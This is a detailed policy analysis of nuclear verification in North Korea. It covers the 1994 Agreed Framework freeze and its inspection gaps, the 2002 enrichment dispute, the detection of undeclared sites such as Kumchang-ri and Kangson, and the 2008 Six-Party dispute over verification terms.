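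Inspectors also monitored the fuel unloaded in 1994. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997) gives an estimate of about 25 kilograms for the plutonium in that fuel. From April 1996 an American-funded team packed the rods into steel canisters. The IAEA could check that the rods were used reactor fuel and were still there, but North Korea would not let it measure how much plutonium they contained.

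In March 1996, North Korea let the IAEA resume ordinary inspections at sites the freeze did not cover: its research reactor, a fuel store, two small test assemblies and about 30 places with minor amounts of nuclear material. Inspectors could take measurements and examine the nuclear material accounts, but they could not take environmental swipes, which are routine at similar facilities elsewhere.

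### What the inspectors could not check

In 1998 the IAEA was confident that operations and construction had stopped at all five facilities. There is little reason to doubt this, since inspectors were on site and the equipment was under seal. But the freeze also covered components and waste, where GAO found several gaps.

The two unfinished reactors needed many graphite blocks to surround their fuel. North Korea said it had made about half the blocks for the smaller reactor and none for the larger. The former US defence secretary had testified that the reactors were due for completion in 1995 and 1996, so North Korea should already have made most of the blocks. North Korea explained that it had stopped making components in July 1993, once it began discussing replacement reactors with the United States. That is plausible, but the IAEA did not have enough information to rule out a hidden stock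 of blocks.

At the reprocessing plant, North Korea insisted on running the mixer-settlers for a short time each month. These machines separate plutonium from uranium and waste, and North Korea told the IAEA it wanted them in working order in case the agreement collapsed. Inspectors watched these sessions and made surprise visits in between, but could not be sure that nobody ran the machines at other times. In 1996 North Korea agreed to a demonstration of sensors that could detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals, and the IAEA expected to install them in mid-1998.

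The liquid waste tanks were a more serious problem, because they held evidence of how much plutonium the plant had separated before 1992. Seals and cameras were not enough, since somebody might have pumped waste out or mixed in other liquids through pipes that inspectors could not reach. The IAEA asked to install instruments to continuously measure the level and density of the liquid. North Korea refused, and it also refused to allow swipes or other samples at the plant.

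North Korea and the IAEA also disagreed about access to some technical buildings at the frozen sites. North Korea said it had agreed to freeze only buildings directly related to its nuclear programme, and would consider visits to others case by case. American officials had no evidence that anyone was misusing these buildings, but worried about the precedent.

These disputes stemmed from the unresolved argument from 1993 about whether the safeguards agreement still applied in full. North Korea now claimed that inspectors were at the frozen plants solely because of its deal with the United States. On that view, it did not have to answer questions about its past, including those about the waste tanks, until the reactor project was well advanced.

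### How waiting destroyed evidence

The postponement did more harm than American officials expected in 1994, because some of the evidence was radioactive and would decay. They had treated it as an inconvenience that did not threaten US security.

Inspectors can estimate how long a fuel rod was irradiated, without cutting it open, by measuring the radiation from its short-lived by-products. Laboratories commonly use caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two years, so about a quarter remains after four years and 6 percent after eight. As these by-products decayed, inspectors were losing the ability to work out how the reactor had produced its plutonium. They could have measured the total amount of plutonium at almost any date, because it hardly decays in that time.

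The best time to take these measurements was while technicians were packing the rods into canisters. The IAEA had planned to measure them then, but North Korea said it was premature. Measuring the rods later would mean reopening the canisters, at considerable extra cost. By 1998 GAO reported that the necessary isotopes were "dying out". That left destructive analysis, which would probably mean shipping corroded, highly radioactive rods abroad and taking them apart. The IAEA thought that rods removed from the reactor before 1994 might hold critical evidence about the reactor's history, but those rods had been decaying even longer.

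From 1995 the IAEA warned repeatedly that any chance of verifying North Korea's declaration "might be lost" without early agreement on preserving the evidence. The State Department told its diplomats to argue that "full cooperation" with the freeze included preservation by definition. But GAO found that neither the Agreed Framework nor the agreements implementing it mentioned preservation in connection with the freeze, and American officials conceded that the requirement was only implicit. North Korea's refusal to agree on preservation was obstructive, but it was consistent with the timetable the United States had signed.

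Another flaw in the schedule was that inspections could delay the reactors. In September 2000 the IAEA determined that it would need three to four years to verify the declaration, even with full cooperation. The consortium building the reactors later set mid-2005 for delivery of the first key components. Inspections would therefore have had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to avoid holding up the project. North Korea maintained that nothing had to begin until the "significant portion" was complete. Waiting until then could have left the reactor buildings without a reactor for several years. According to the IAEA's fact sheet, North Korea had still not agreed even to discuss the work programme after 17 rounds of technical talks.

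### Late reactors, late oil and limited trade

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, was responsible for the reactors and the oil, and fell behind on both. North Korea at first refused reactors from South Korea, and the supply contract took 14 months instead of the intended six. Workers broke ground in August 1997 but did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, a year before the original target for completing the whole project. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* puts the earliest realistic date for a working reactor at 2008.

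KEDO often lacked the money to pay for the oil. Diamond (1998) reported in *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon* that by the end of May 1998 KEDO had delivered 130,000 of the 500,000 tons due by October and was $47 million in debt. South Korea and Japan, which were to pay most of the cost of the reactors, considered the oil an American responsibility, but many members of Congress opposed paying for it.

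The two sides had also promised to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months. On 20 January 1995, one day before the deadline, the United States allowed telephone links, credit card use and some imports of magnesite, a mineral used in steelmaking. It then declined to go much further until there was progress on other matters, such as the return of the remains of American soldiers from the Korean War. The Agreed Framework did not specify how far barriers had to fall, so the United States could say it had complied while North Korea could say it had received almost nothing. President Clinton ended most economic sanctions only in June 2000, in exchange for a pause in missile tests.

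North Korea used the freeze to press these complaints. In April 1998 it stopped the American team's work on the spent fuel, and in May it threatened to "open and readjust" the frozen plants. But the seals stayed in place, and packing of the fuel eventually resumed and finished in April 2000.

### The enrichment intelligence of 2002

The Agreed Framework does not mention uranium enrichment, but it required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment plants. North Korea's safeguards agreement also covered any enriched uranium it made. A secret plant would have broken North Korea's commitments, but only intelligence agencies were looking for one. They had already made one embarrassing mistake. They suspected that an underground site at Kumchang-ri housed a reactor, but American visitors found none there in 1999.

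Signs of North Korean interest in centrifuges had built up during the 1990s, including reports of help from Pakistan. Kerr's *North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Efforts Shrouded in Mystery* uses official testimony to trace how quickly the American assessment changed in 2002. In June a National Intelligence Estimate described at least a research project. In July intelligence indicated that North Korea was acquiring many more centrifuges than analysts had thought, and by September they judged that it had begun a production programme.

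In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, possibly by the middle of the decade. It dated the start of the centrifuge effort to about two years earlier. Other officials gave dates ranging from 1994 to 1999. Some may have been dating the first suspicious purchases and others the decision to build a plant, but the dates also varied because so little of the effort was visible.

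The evidence consisted largely of what North Korea had bought or tried to buy. According to accounts in Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002*, American officials who briefed South Korea in October could not say where the plant was. South Korea's intelligence service pointed out that the aluminium tubes had other uses, including in missiles, and that nobody had shown that North Korea had all the essential equipment. A former senior American official said that nobody could say with confidence that there was anything more than components.

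This evidence supported the charge that North Korea was pursuing enrichment much better than it supported a date for the first bomb. North Korea showed American visitors a centrifuge hall in 2010, but there was no public evidence of a working plant in the mid-2000s.

### What was said in Pyongyang

James Kelly, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, raised the issue in Pyongyang on 3 October 2002. He had instructions to read a statement saying that North Korea must dismantle the programme before wider talks could begin. He presented no evidence. The vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, denied the accusation. The next day a more senior official, Kang Sok Ju, gave a long reply that the two governments have described differently ever since.

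On 16 October, State Department spokesman Boucher (2002) announced in *North Korea Nuclear Program Violates Treaty Commitments* that North Korean officials had "acknowledged that they have such a program". North Korean diplomats said Kang had claimed only that their country was "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons and more powerful things.

Sigal compares the participants' accounts. David Straub, a State Department official in Kelly's delegation, said Kang never flatly stated that North Korea had an enrichment programme. But Kang talked about the accusation for half an hour, and every member of the delegation independently concluded that he was acknowledging the programme. The delegation's Korean speakers then went to the British embassy and pieced together a near-transcript from their notes. The cable to Washington said the North Koreans had "defiantly" admitted the programme, and Straub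 later wished he had written "acknowledge" instead of "admit". Don Oberdorfer and Robert Carlin, historians of the two Koreas, concluded that the reconstructed transcript contained no admission.

The accounts conflict even on whether Kelly asked Kang to explain himself. A North Korean diplomat said Kelly did and Kang refused, while Oberdorfer and Carlin say Kelly asked nothing. The delegation's shared impression is good evidence that Kang wanted the Americans to think there was a programme, although they already believed in it when they arrived. Kang may have been trying to start a negotiation, since he also proposed terms that included a promise of non-aggression. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, later wrote that Kelly's instructions had prevented him from exploring a possible opening.

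Even a clear confession would not have revealed how many centrifuges existed or where they were. The IAEA wrote to North Korea on 17 and 18 October asking whether the American report was accurate, and offered to send a senior team. North Korea never answered the question, and no inspector checked the claim on site.

### Nineteen days in December

KEDO decided on 14 November to suspend oil deliveries from December. In a letter to the IAEA dated 12 December, Ri, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, called ending the freeze a "just counter measure" to the collapse of the deal. The dates below come mainly from IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) and from Froscher.

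| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras |
| 21 December | Inspectors report that North Korea has cut most seals at the reactor |
| 22 December | It cuts the seals and disables the cameras at the spent fuel pond |
| 23–24 December | It does the same at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants |
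| 26 December | Operators begin loading fresh fuel into the reactor |
| 27 December | North Korea tells the inspectors to leave |
| 31 December | The last two inspectors are due to depart |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT |
| End of June 2003 | It has finished reprocessing the stored fuel |

Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as the IAEA's Director General, tried to separate the inspections from the American deal. He accepted that North Korea was restarting its plants and proposed that inspectors apply ordinary safeguards to the running plants instead of monitoring a freeze. His staff sent a list of the seals and cameras that would have to stay. North Korea replied that the freeze had never rested on any agreement with the IAEA, so the inspectors' mission had ended when the freeze did. The dispute over the inspectors' legal rights had limited their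 access to the waste tanks for years, and North Korea now used it to justify expelling them.

The monitoring gave prompt warning. Inspectors watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, and took the cut seals and the tapes home. Other governments knew within days that the fuel was no longer monitored, but the IAEA could not stop North Korea from taking it to the reprocessing plant.

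North Korea told inspectors the reactor would be running again within one to two months, and it did restart. The reprocessing plant took about six months to process the roughly 8,000 rods, which yielded enough plutonium for four or five weapons, according to Froscher. Keeping the mixer-settlers in working order probably helped. The fuel had also remained in the country, because the Agreed Framework did not require its removal until key components for the first new reactor began to arrive.

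### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The CIA estimated in 2002 that the small reactor could produce about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. At that rate, eight more years of normal operation would have yielded nearly 50 kilograms, about twice as much as the stored fuel contained. This is the firmest estimate of what the freeze prevented, because the reactor already worked and inspectors confirmed that it was off.

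Much larger claims about the freeze depend on the unfinished reactors. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, said in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons. At Gallucci's rate of nearly 30 bombs a year, that would have taken more than three years with both reactors at full output, which was possible if they had opened close to schedule. But if North Korea was telling the truth about the graphite, the reactors were further from completion than American officials believed. The missing graphite blocks, which also worried inspectors, therefore make it hard to say how much the freeze achieved.

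The freeze's effect on the large reactors outlasted the freeze. In 2002, the CIA expected that North Korea would need several more years to complete them. By contrast, North Korea recovered the plutonium in the stored fuel within months of expelling the inspectors.

None of these figures includes uranium. While inspectors were checking seals at Yongbyon, North Korea was buying centrifuge equipment.

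## How well were undeclared sites detected?

North Korea let inspectors into declared plants, but other governments had to look for undeclared ones from outside, using satellite images, trade records and defectors' accounts. These methods led to a costly false alarm at Kumchang-ri and failed to reveal a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. Analysts argued for six years about whether suspicions of uranium enrichment at a third site, Kangson, were correct.

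### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Satellite pictures from 1989 showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres northwest of Yongbyon. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, American suspicion deepened with the discovery that the military construction crew that had built the Yongbyon complex was also working there. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and the dams and pipelines could have been part of a cooling system. However, none of this was specific to nuclear work, and North Korea puts many important sites underground.

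The suspicion nearly ended American funding for the Agreed Framework. In autumn 1998 some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. Congress eventually provided $35 million, on condition that the president certify that North Korea was not conducting nuclear activities outside the agreement. President Clinton therefore needed to know what was in the tunnels, but the Agreed Framework gave American officials no right to inspect them.

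American officials had to bargain for a visit instead. North Korean officials said at first that the site was for storing food, and later that it served national security. They asked for $300 million, and reportedly for a million tons of food. After four rounds of talks, they agreed on 16 March 1999 to a visit in May and further visits later. In return, the United States would start a pilot project to improve potato production.

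On 17 May, three days before the team entered the tunnels, American officials announced another 400,000 tons of food aid, bringing the total for the year to 600,000. NTI values that at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had originally demanded. The officials insisted that the aid was purely humanitarian and that they were not paying for access. The timing makes this hard to accept in full, although the United States had also given 500,000 tons in 1998, before any deal on access.

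A team of 14 Americans spent 20 to 22 May at the site. State Department spokesman Rubin (1999) reported in *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* that they measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, crossing them several times at their own pace. Excavation was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. A second visit in May 2000 confirmed the result.

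North Korea is unlikely to have moved equipment out before the visit, because a reactor or reprocessing plant would have left foundations and pipework behind, and the visitors found bare rock. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that sceptics thought it might have done so, because satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site beforehand. North Korea had two months' notice of the visit. But Rubin said that construction had not reached the stage at which relevant equipment would be expected. The visitors could therefore establish that the tunnels held nothing nuclear in 1999, but not that North Korea had never planned to put anything nuclear there.

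### A centrifuge hall in a known building

On 12 November 2010, North Korea showed its enrichment plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and two colleagues from Stanford University. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from an observation deck at two long halls, which his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges. He had expected a "couple of dozen", according to *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (Crail). North Korea had announced enrichment experiments in 2009, but on all six of Hecker's earlier trips, officials had denied that the country had any enrichment programme.

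Hecker had visited the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for making metal fuel rods, to check that North Korea had disabled it. American officials kept checking until April 2009, when North Korea expelled them along with the IAEA's inspectors. Hecker's hosts said that work on the centrifuge plant began that month and finished a few days before his later visit. He thought this was too fast for a plant built from scratch and concluded that North Korea must first have installed the centrifuges somewhere else and then moved them to Yongbyon.

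The chief process engineer told Hecker that the plant had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, a measure of the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes. That is about four units per centrifuge, which is plausible for the Pakistani P-2 design that Hecker believed he was seeing. With that capacity, the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if operators reconnected the cascades, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one or two weapons. Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running.

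On the same trip, Hecker saw the foundations of a new light-water reactor. Analysts had already spotted the pit, which measured 40 metres by 50 and was easy to see in satellite pictures. But North Korea had put the centrifuges in an existing building with a renovated exterior, and Hecker wrote that the plant had been "undetected in the middle of" the fuel fabrication site. Intelligence agencies may have known more than they disclosed. Outside analysts could not tell from even frequent satellite pictures that the building now held centrifuges, although an inspector could have found out by going inside.

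### How analysts found Kangson

North Korea began building the Kangson complex on farmland near Pyongyang in 2001, and the main building looked finished from outside by January 2003. *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (The Diplomat, 2018) cites a US intelligence source who said that American agencies noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010.

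According to *Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright, 2018), the information that led to the site becoming public first came from a defector who said he had worked near the plant, though not in it. By about 2016 South Korea had passed this information to allied governments without judging whether it was true, and several of them began their own analysis. Albright published the site's name in May 2018 without knowing its exact location.

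The *Washington Post* then reported the name as "Kangson". Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute in California noticed that this was a colonial-era name for the town of Chollima. They searched the area for large buildings and ruled out those that North Korea's leaders had visited in state propaganda footage, which showed what the buildings were for. This left one large building inside a walled perimeter. Its roof was free of snow in all eight winter images the team examined, which suggested that something inside was giving off heat. A US government source confirmed to The Diplomat that this was the site American agencies called Kangson, but Lewis said his team could not tell whether it was an enrichment plant.

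### Six years of dispute

Other analysts found details that did not fit an enrichment plant. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) found little tangible evidence of enrichment. Albright considered the building a reasonable candidate, but he could not find the cooling units that centrifuges need in a hot summer, and he saw more truck traffic than such a plant should require. One government had also given him the names of four places where defectors said there were enrichment plants, and Kangson was not among them.

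Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, made the most detailed case against Kangson being an enrichment plant, in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). The windows suggested that the building might have two floors, but engineers usually mount centrifuges on concrete pads weighing hundreds of kilograms, which are hard to put upstairs. An enrichment plant there should also have handled 40 to 60 large cylinders of uranium gas a year at full capacity, yet governments watching the site told a UN panel that they had seen no cylinder transfers. Heinonen thought it more likely that Kangson made parts for centrifuges, but said that only an on-site inspection could establish its function.

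American officials had stronger suspicions but no proof. In December 2020, a source familiar with US intelligence told Reuters that there were reasons to believe Kangson was enriching uranium but that the evidence was inconclusive, according to Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*. On 26 August 2024, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) still noted only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant. It also recorded that North Korea had added an annex to Kangson's main building that spring.

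Less than three weeks later, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges at an unnamed plant. Sam Lair, a researcher on Lewis's team, found that the outline of the walls in one photograph matched the new annex, according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). In November, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the photographs were consistent with the main building and the annex, and referred to an "undeclared enrichment facility at Kangson". Analysts needed both kinds of evidence because the satellite images did not show centrifuges and the photographs did not show a location. Even then, some people thought Kim had been at Yongbyon or somewhere else, according to Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum*.

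The photographs do not prove that Heinonen was wrong in 2020. They show centrifuges in 2024 but not when North Korea installed them. Albright had raised the possibility that North Korea put up the building for another purpose and converted it later.

The photographs also cast doubt on some of the higher estimates of Kangson's capacity. In 2018 a US intelligence source put its output at twice that of Yongbyon, and some intelligence analysts believed it held up to 12,000 centrifuges. Lewis and Lair, in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, used the photographs to estimate that Kangson's main building held 3,936. By their figures, it could make 73 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, less than the 86 kilograms from the two halls Yongbyon had in 2018.

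### The known enrichment sites in 2026

Inspectors are still barred, so the evidence comes from satellites and from what North Korea chooses to reveal. The table shows these two kinds of evidence separately for the three known plants.

| Plant | Satellite images | North Korea's photographs | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Yongbyon plant | Construction of an annex in 2021–22 and a further extension in autumn 2026 | Centrifuge cascades, in early 2025 | What the new extension contains |
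| Kangson | Construction of the main building from 2001 and an annex in 2024 | Cascades, and the installation of centrifuges in the annex | When enrichment began |
| Second Yongbyon plant | Construction from December 2024 of a building similar in size to Kangson | Cascades on two floors, in June 2026 | How many of the machines are running |

Analysts spotted the second Yongbyon plant quickly. Construction began in mid-December 2024, according to Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. By June 2025, a year before North Korea showed the inside, Grossi had told the IAEA's Board that the building resembled the Kangson plant. The plant was easier to detect because it was a new building rather than a conversion, and because analysts could by then compare it with earlier plants.

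Analysts were less successful at estimating the capacity of the new Yongbyon enrichment building from the outside. In June 2025, Lewis and Lair considered layouts of 24, 28 or 32 cascades and expected the building to produce 98 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year in the worst case. Photographs from Kim's visit in June 2026 showed cascades on the upper and lower floors. The IAEA concluded in a report released that September that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

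VERTIC, a London organisation that researches verification, also counted 28 cascades, but its total of about 9,184 centrifuges implies twice as many per cascade as Lewis and Lair assumed. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* puts the resulting estimate at about 160 kilograms a year, so the earlier worst case was nearly 40 percent too low. The photographs also weaken one of Heinonen's arguments about Kangson, because North Korea can evidently put centrifuges upstairs, at least in a recent building.

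The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's estimate that all the known plants together have the capacity to produce about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, more than 13 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Nobody outside North Korea can measure actual output. The IAEA found indications that the Kangson annex began operating in January 2026, but it has said that without access it cannot confirm whether a facility is running or how its equipment is arranged.

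In November 2026 Grossi reported the further extension to the original Yongbyon plant. Builders had started it in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to ABC News. *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) notes that the news service NK Pro had already reported the work in September. Analysts photograph the complex so often that new construction there no longer stays hidden for long.

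North Korea may still have plants that nobody has publicly identified. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that North Korea was operating four enrichment facilities, one more than the table lists, though he may have been counting buildings differently. Trade records are also consistent with another plant. Albright lists purchases detected by governments between 2002 and 2010 that would have been enough for at least 10,500 centrifuges. By Lewis and Lair's estimates, the halls completed by 2013 held only about 8,500. The rest may have broken, as thousands of machines did in Pakistan and Iran, or they may be at another site.

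### Why a suspicion needs a right of access

Even good analysts raise many false alarms when most suspicious-looking sites are innocent. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 suspicious-looking sites, and 5 of them are undeclared facilities. If analysts flag 80 percent of the real facilities and 10 percent of the innocent sites, they will flag 4 real facilities and about 10 innocent sites.

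| | Real | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The chance that a flagged site is real is therefore:

4 / (4 + 9.5) ≈ 0.30

About 70 percent of the alarms are false, although the analysts judge most real sites and most innocent sites correctly. Innocent sites outnumber real ones 19 to 1, so even a low error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

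One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second source. If that source is just as accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first source's, it will flag 3.2 of the 4 real sites and only 0.95 of the 9.5 innocent ones. A site flagged twice is then 77 percent likely to be real, but the analysts would miss 1.8 of the 5 real sites instead of 1. The sources also may not be independent. Several governments studied Kangson because South Korea had passed them the same defector's story, so their interest was not independent confirmation.

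Inspectors with access to all the flagged sites could separate the real ones from the rest, but they would make nine or ten wasted trips. That is tolerable if such visits are routine, but much less so if each one needs its own negotiation, as at Kumchang-ri. North Korea first asked for $300 million for access there, and at that price 13 or 14 visits would cost about $4 billion. Inspectors would also still miss the real site that nobody had flagged, as outside analysts missed the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon.

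If other governments have no right of access, they also cannot learn much from a refusal. A state with a hidden plant will want to keep inspectors out, but a state that is protecting ordinary military secrets or hoping for payment may want to as well. North Korea refused access for months to tunnels that turned out to be empty. But if a state has already agreed to such visits, refusing one is itself a violation, as it was when North Korea refused access to the waste sites in 1993.

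## Why did the 2008 talks fail over the order of steps?

The Six-Party agreements of 2007 set out what North Korea would shut down, disable and declare, and what it would get in return. They did not settle how or when anyone would check the declaration. In 2008 the United States required North Korea to accept a plan for checking it before receiving one of the promised benefits, and North Korea responded by stopping the work to disable its facilities at Yongbyon.

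### The phases agreed in 2007

In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the other five countries promised economic cooperation and better relations. Little followed, and in October 2006 North Korea tested its first nuclear device. Negotiators then divided the work into phases in two 2007 agreements, *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (13 February) and *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (3 October), both available in "The World and Japan" Database.

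| Phase | North Korea's part | The other parties' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shutdown | Shut down and seal Yongbyon; readmit IAEA monitors | 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil; the US begins the process of taking North Korea off its terrorism list |
| 2. Disablement and declaration | Disable three plants at Yongbyon and submit a "complete and correct" declaration, both by 31 December 2007 | The rest of 1 million tons of oil or its equivalent; the US fulfils its commitments on the terrorism list and trade restrictions |
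| 3. Dismantlement | Take the plants apart; give up weapons and nuclear material | Normal relations with the US; detailed terms never agreed |

The first phase was due within 60 days, but North Korea did not shut the reactor down until July. It had waited for the return of about $25 million frozen at a bank in Macau.

For the second phase, North Korea agreed to 11 steps to disable its nuclear plants, chosen so that restarting them would take about a year. Shin Yon Kim reports in *The Torturous Dilemma* that North Korea had completed eight by the end of 2007. It still had to unload about 8,000 spent fuel rods, remove the machinery that moved the reactor's control rods, and bend its stock of fresh fuel rods to make them unusable.

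North Korea had been on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1988, after the bombing of a South Korean airliner. Removal mattered more politically than economically. Crail points out in *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks* that other American laws imposed many of the same restrictions.

The October agreement uses the word "verifiable" to describe the final goal and the disablement measures. It contains no procedure for checking the declaration and does not make delisting depend on one. It also gives no date for delisting. The United States was to act "in parallel with the DPRK's actions".

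### Seven boxes of records

North Korea missed the December deadline for the declaration, although it maintained that it had already told the United States the contents in November. The November draft listed about 30 kilograms of plutonium, while American intelligence estimated 40 to 50. It left out uranium enrichment and the reactor that, according to the United States, North Korea had helped Syria build and Israel had bombed in September 2007.

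Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, and his counterpart Kim Gye Gwan reached a compromise in Singapore in April 2008. North Korea would formally declare its plutonium programme, and in a separate confidential document it would "acknowledge" American concerns about enrichment and Syria. The compromise got the talks moving again by leaving two of the hardest questions out of the formal declaration.

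On 10 May the American envoy Sung Kim walked across the border into South Korea with seven boxes of operating records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The records filled more than 18,000 pages and went back to 1986. They reportedly described three main reprocessing campaigns, in 1990, 2003 and 2005. For the years before 1992, they apparently repeated the account that the IAEA's samples had contradicted.

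North Korea gave its declaration to China, which chaired the talks, on 26 June. It reportedly stated that the country had separated about 38 kilograms of plutonium, of which 26 had gone into weapons and 2 into the 2006 test. Crail's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* gives the total as about 37 kilograms and cites an American estimate of up to 50. At the top of that estimate, the difference was 12 or 13 kilograms, more than the IAEA's figure for one weapon.

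The next day North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of invited journalists. This was not one of the agreed steps, and North Korea billed the United States $2.5 million for it.

### Washington's change to the order

On the day of the declaration, President Bush lifted restrictions under the Trading with the Enemy Act and gave Congress the required 45 days' notice of delisting. But Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had already said that the administration would first judge how well North Korea was cooperating on verification. According to 38 North, she acknowledged that Washington had moved up issues "that were to be taken up in phase three".

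Hill defended the change at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Armed Services, *The North Korean Six-Party Talks and Implementation Activities* (2008), arguing that a declaration and its verification go together. This is hard to dispute, because North Korea had promised a complete and correct declaration, and nobody could tell without checking whether it had delivered one. But that was also a reason to put verification into the October agreement, which the negotiators had not done.

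On 12 July the six parties agreed that verification would include visits to facilities, reviews of documents and interviews with technical staff, plus any other measures all six accepted. The IAEA would only advise and assist. The United States then went much further in a four-page draft protocol, asking for full access "upon request" to any site, declared or not, including military ones. Shin Yon Kim reports that China and Russia had strong reservations about the draft, and that Hill argued against its most far-reaching provisions but more senior officials overruled him. North Korea called the access terms "coercive".

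The notice period ended on 11 August, and the United States did not delist North Korea. US officials said that 45 days was a minimum, not a deadline. North Korea stopped disablement on 14 August and announced this 12 days later in a Foreign Ministry statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea statement on suspending activities to disable nuclear facilities* (2008). The Ministry said that no agreement made verification a condition for delisting. It said that verification belonged to the final phase, when the other parties should also verify that there were no American nuclear weapons in or around South Korea.

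North Korea was right that the October agreement contained no such condition, but wrong to say that the United States had missed a "fixed date", because the agreement did not set one. North Korea had also said in July that it was ready to cooperate in verifying the declaration, according to the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Foreign Ministry Statement on the disablement of Yonbyon* (2008). It was open to some verification, but would not accept the American terms as a condition for a benefit it thought it had already earned.

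In September North Korea removed IAEA seals and cameras and barred inspectors from the reprocessing plant. Hecker estimated that the plant could resume reprocessing in about a month.

### Written and oral terms in October

Hill went to Pyongyang from 1 to 3 October to save the agreement. On 11 October the State Department announced that North Korea had accepted a set of verification measures, and Rice signed the delisting the same morning. North Korea then resumed disablement.

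The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008), a one-page fact sheet, listed the measures. It described them as "codified in a joint document" and "certain other understandings", but did not distinguish between the two groups. In the department's *Briefing on North Korea* (2008), Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary for verification, told reporters that North Korea had agreed to everything the Americans wanted. When a reporter asked to see the agreement, Sung Kim refused because the other parties had not yet adopted it.

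North Korea gave its own version on 12 November, reported in AFP's *Pyongyang says it never agreed to nuclear sampling* (2008). The last column of the table shows whether each term was in writing, as far as is publicly known.

| Issue | American account | North Korean account | Written or oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | All declared facilities; undeclared sites by "mutual consent" | Yongbyon only | Unclear |
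| Documents and interviews | Included | Included | Apparently written |
| Sampling | Agreed, including taking samples abroad | Not part of the agreement | Oral, according to US officials |
| Enrichment and nuclear exports | Covered | No checks beyond Yongbyon | Unclear |
| Start of verification | Soon after the six parties adopted a protocol | Only after delivery of all the promised fuel | Unclear |

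The American evidence for the sampling promise was thin. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2008* reproduces a *Washington Times* report that the only written account was a memorandum from Hill to Rice about the conversation. Nobody had signed the joint document or the list of understandings, which the Americans had written. *No Document on N. Korean Pledge to Nuclear Sampling* (Jung, 2008) reports that a senior State Department official conceded there was no written, audio or video evidence of the promise.

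In a later account in 38 North, Sigal attributes detailed concessions to Kim Gye Gwan, including "environmental samples and samples of nuclear waste". However, he cites a discussion paper that the *Washington Post* published on 26 September, before Hill's visit. That document is good evidence of what the Americans were asking for, but not of what Kim accepted.

Kim Gye Gwan may still have promised something orally. Crail notes that North Korea's November statement dealt with the written agreement and did not rule out an oral one. North Korea also said that the written terms applied "at the phase of disablement", which suggested that it might discuss sampling in the third phase. According to Sigal, North Korea had earlier promised orally to cooperate on verification during dismantlement. Hill could have heard a promise of sampling when Kim Gye Gwan meant sampling later, in return for further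 concessions. Without an agreed text, nobody outside the room could tell what had been promised.

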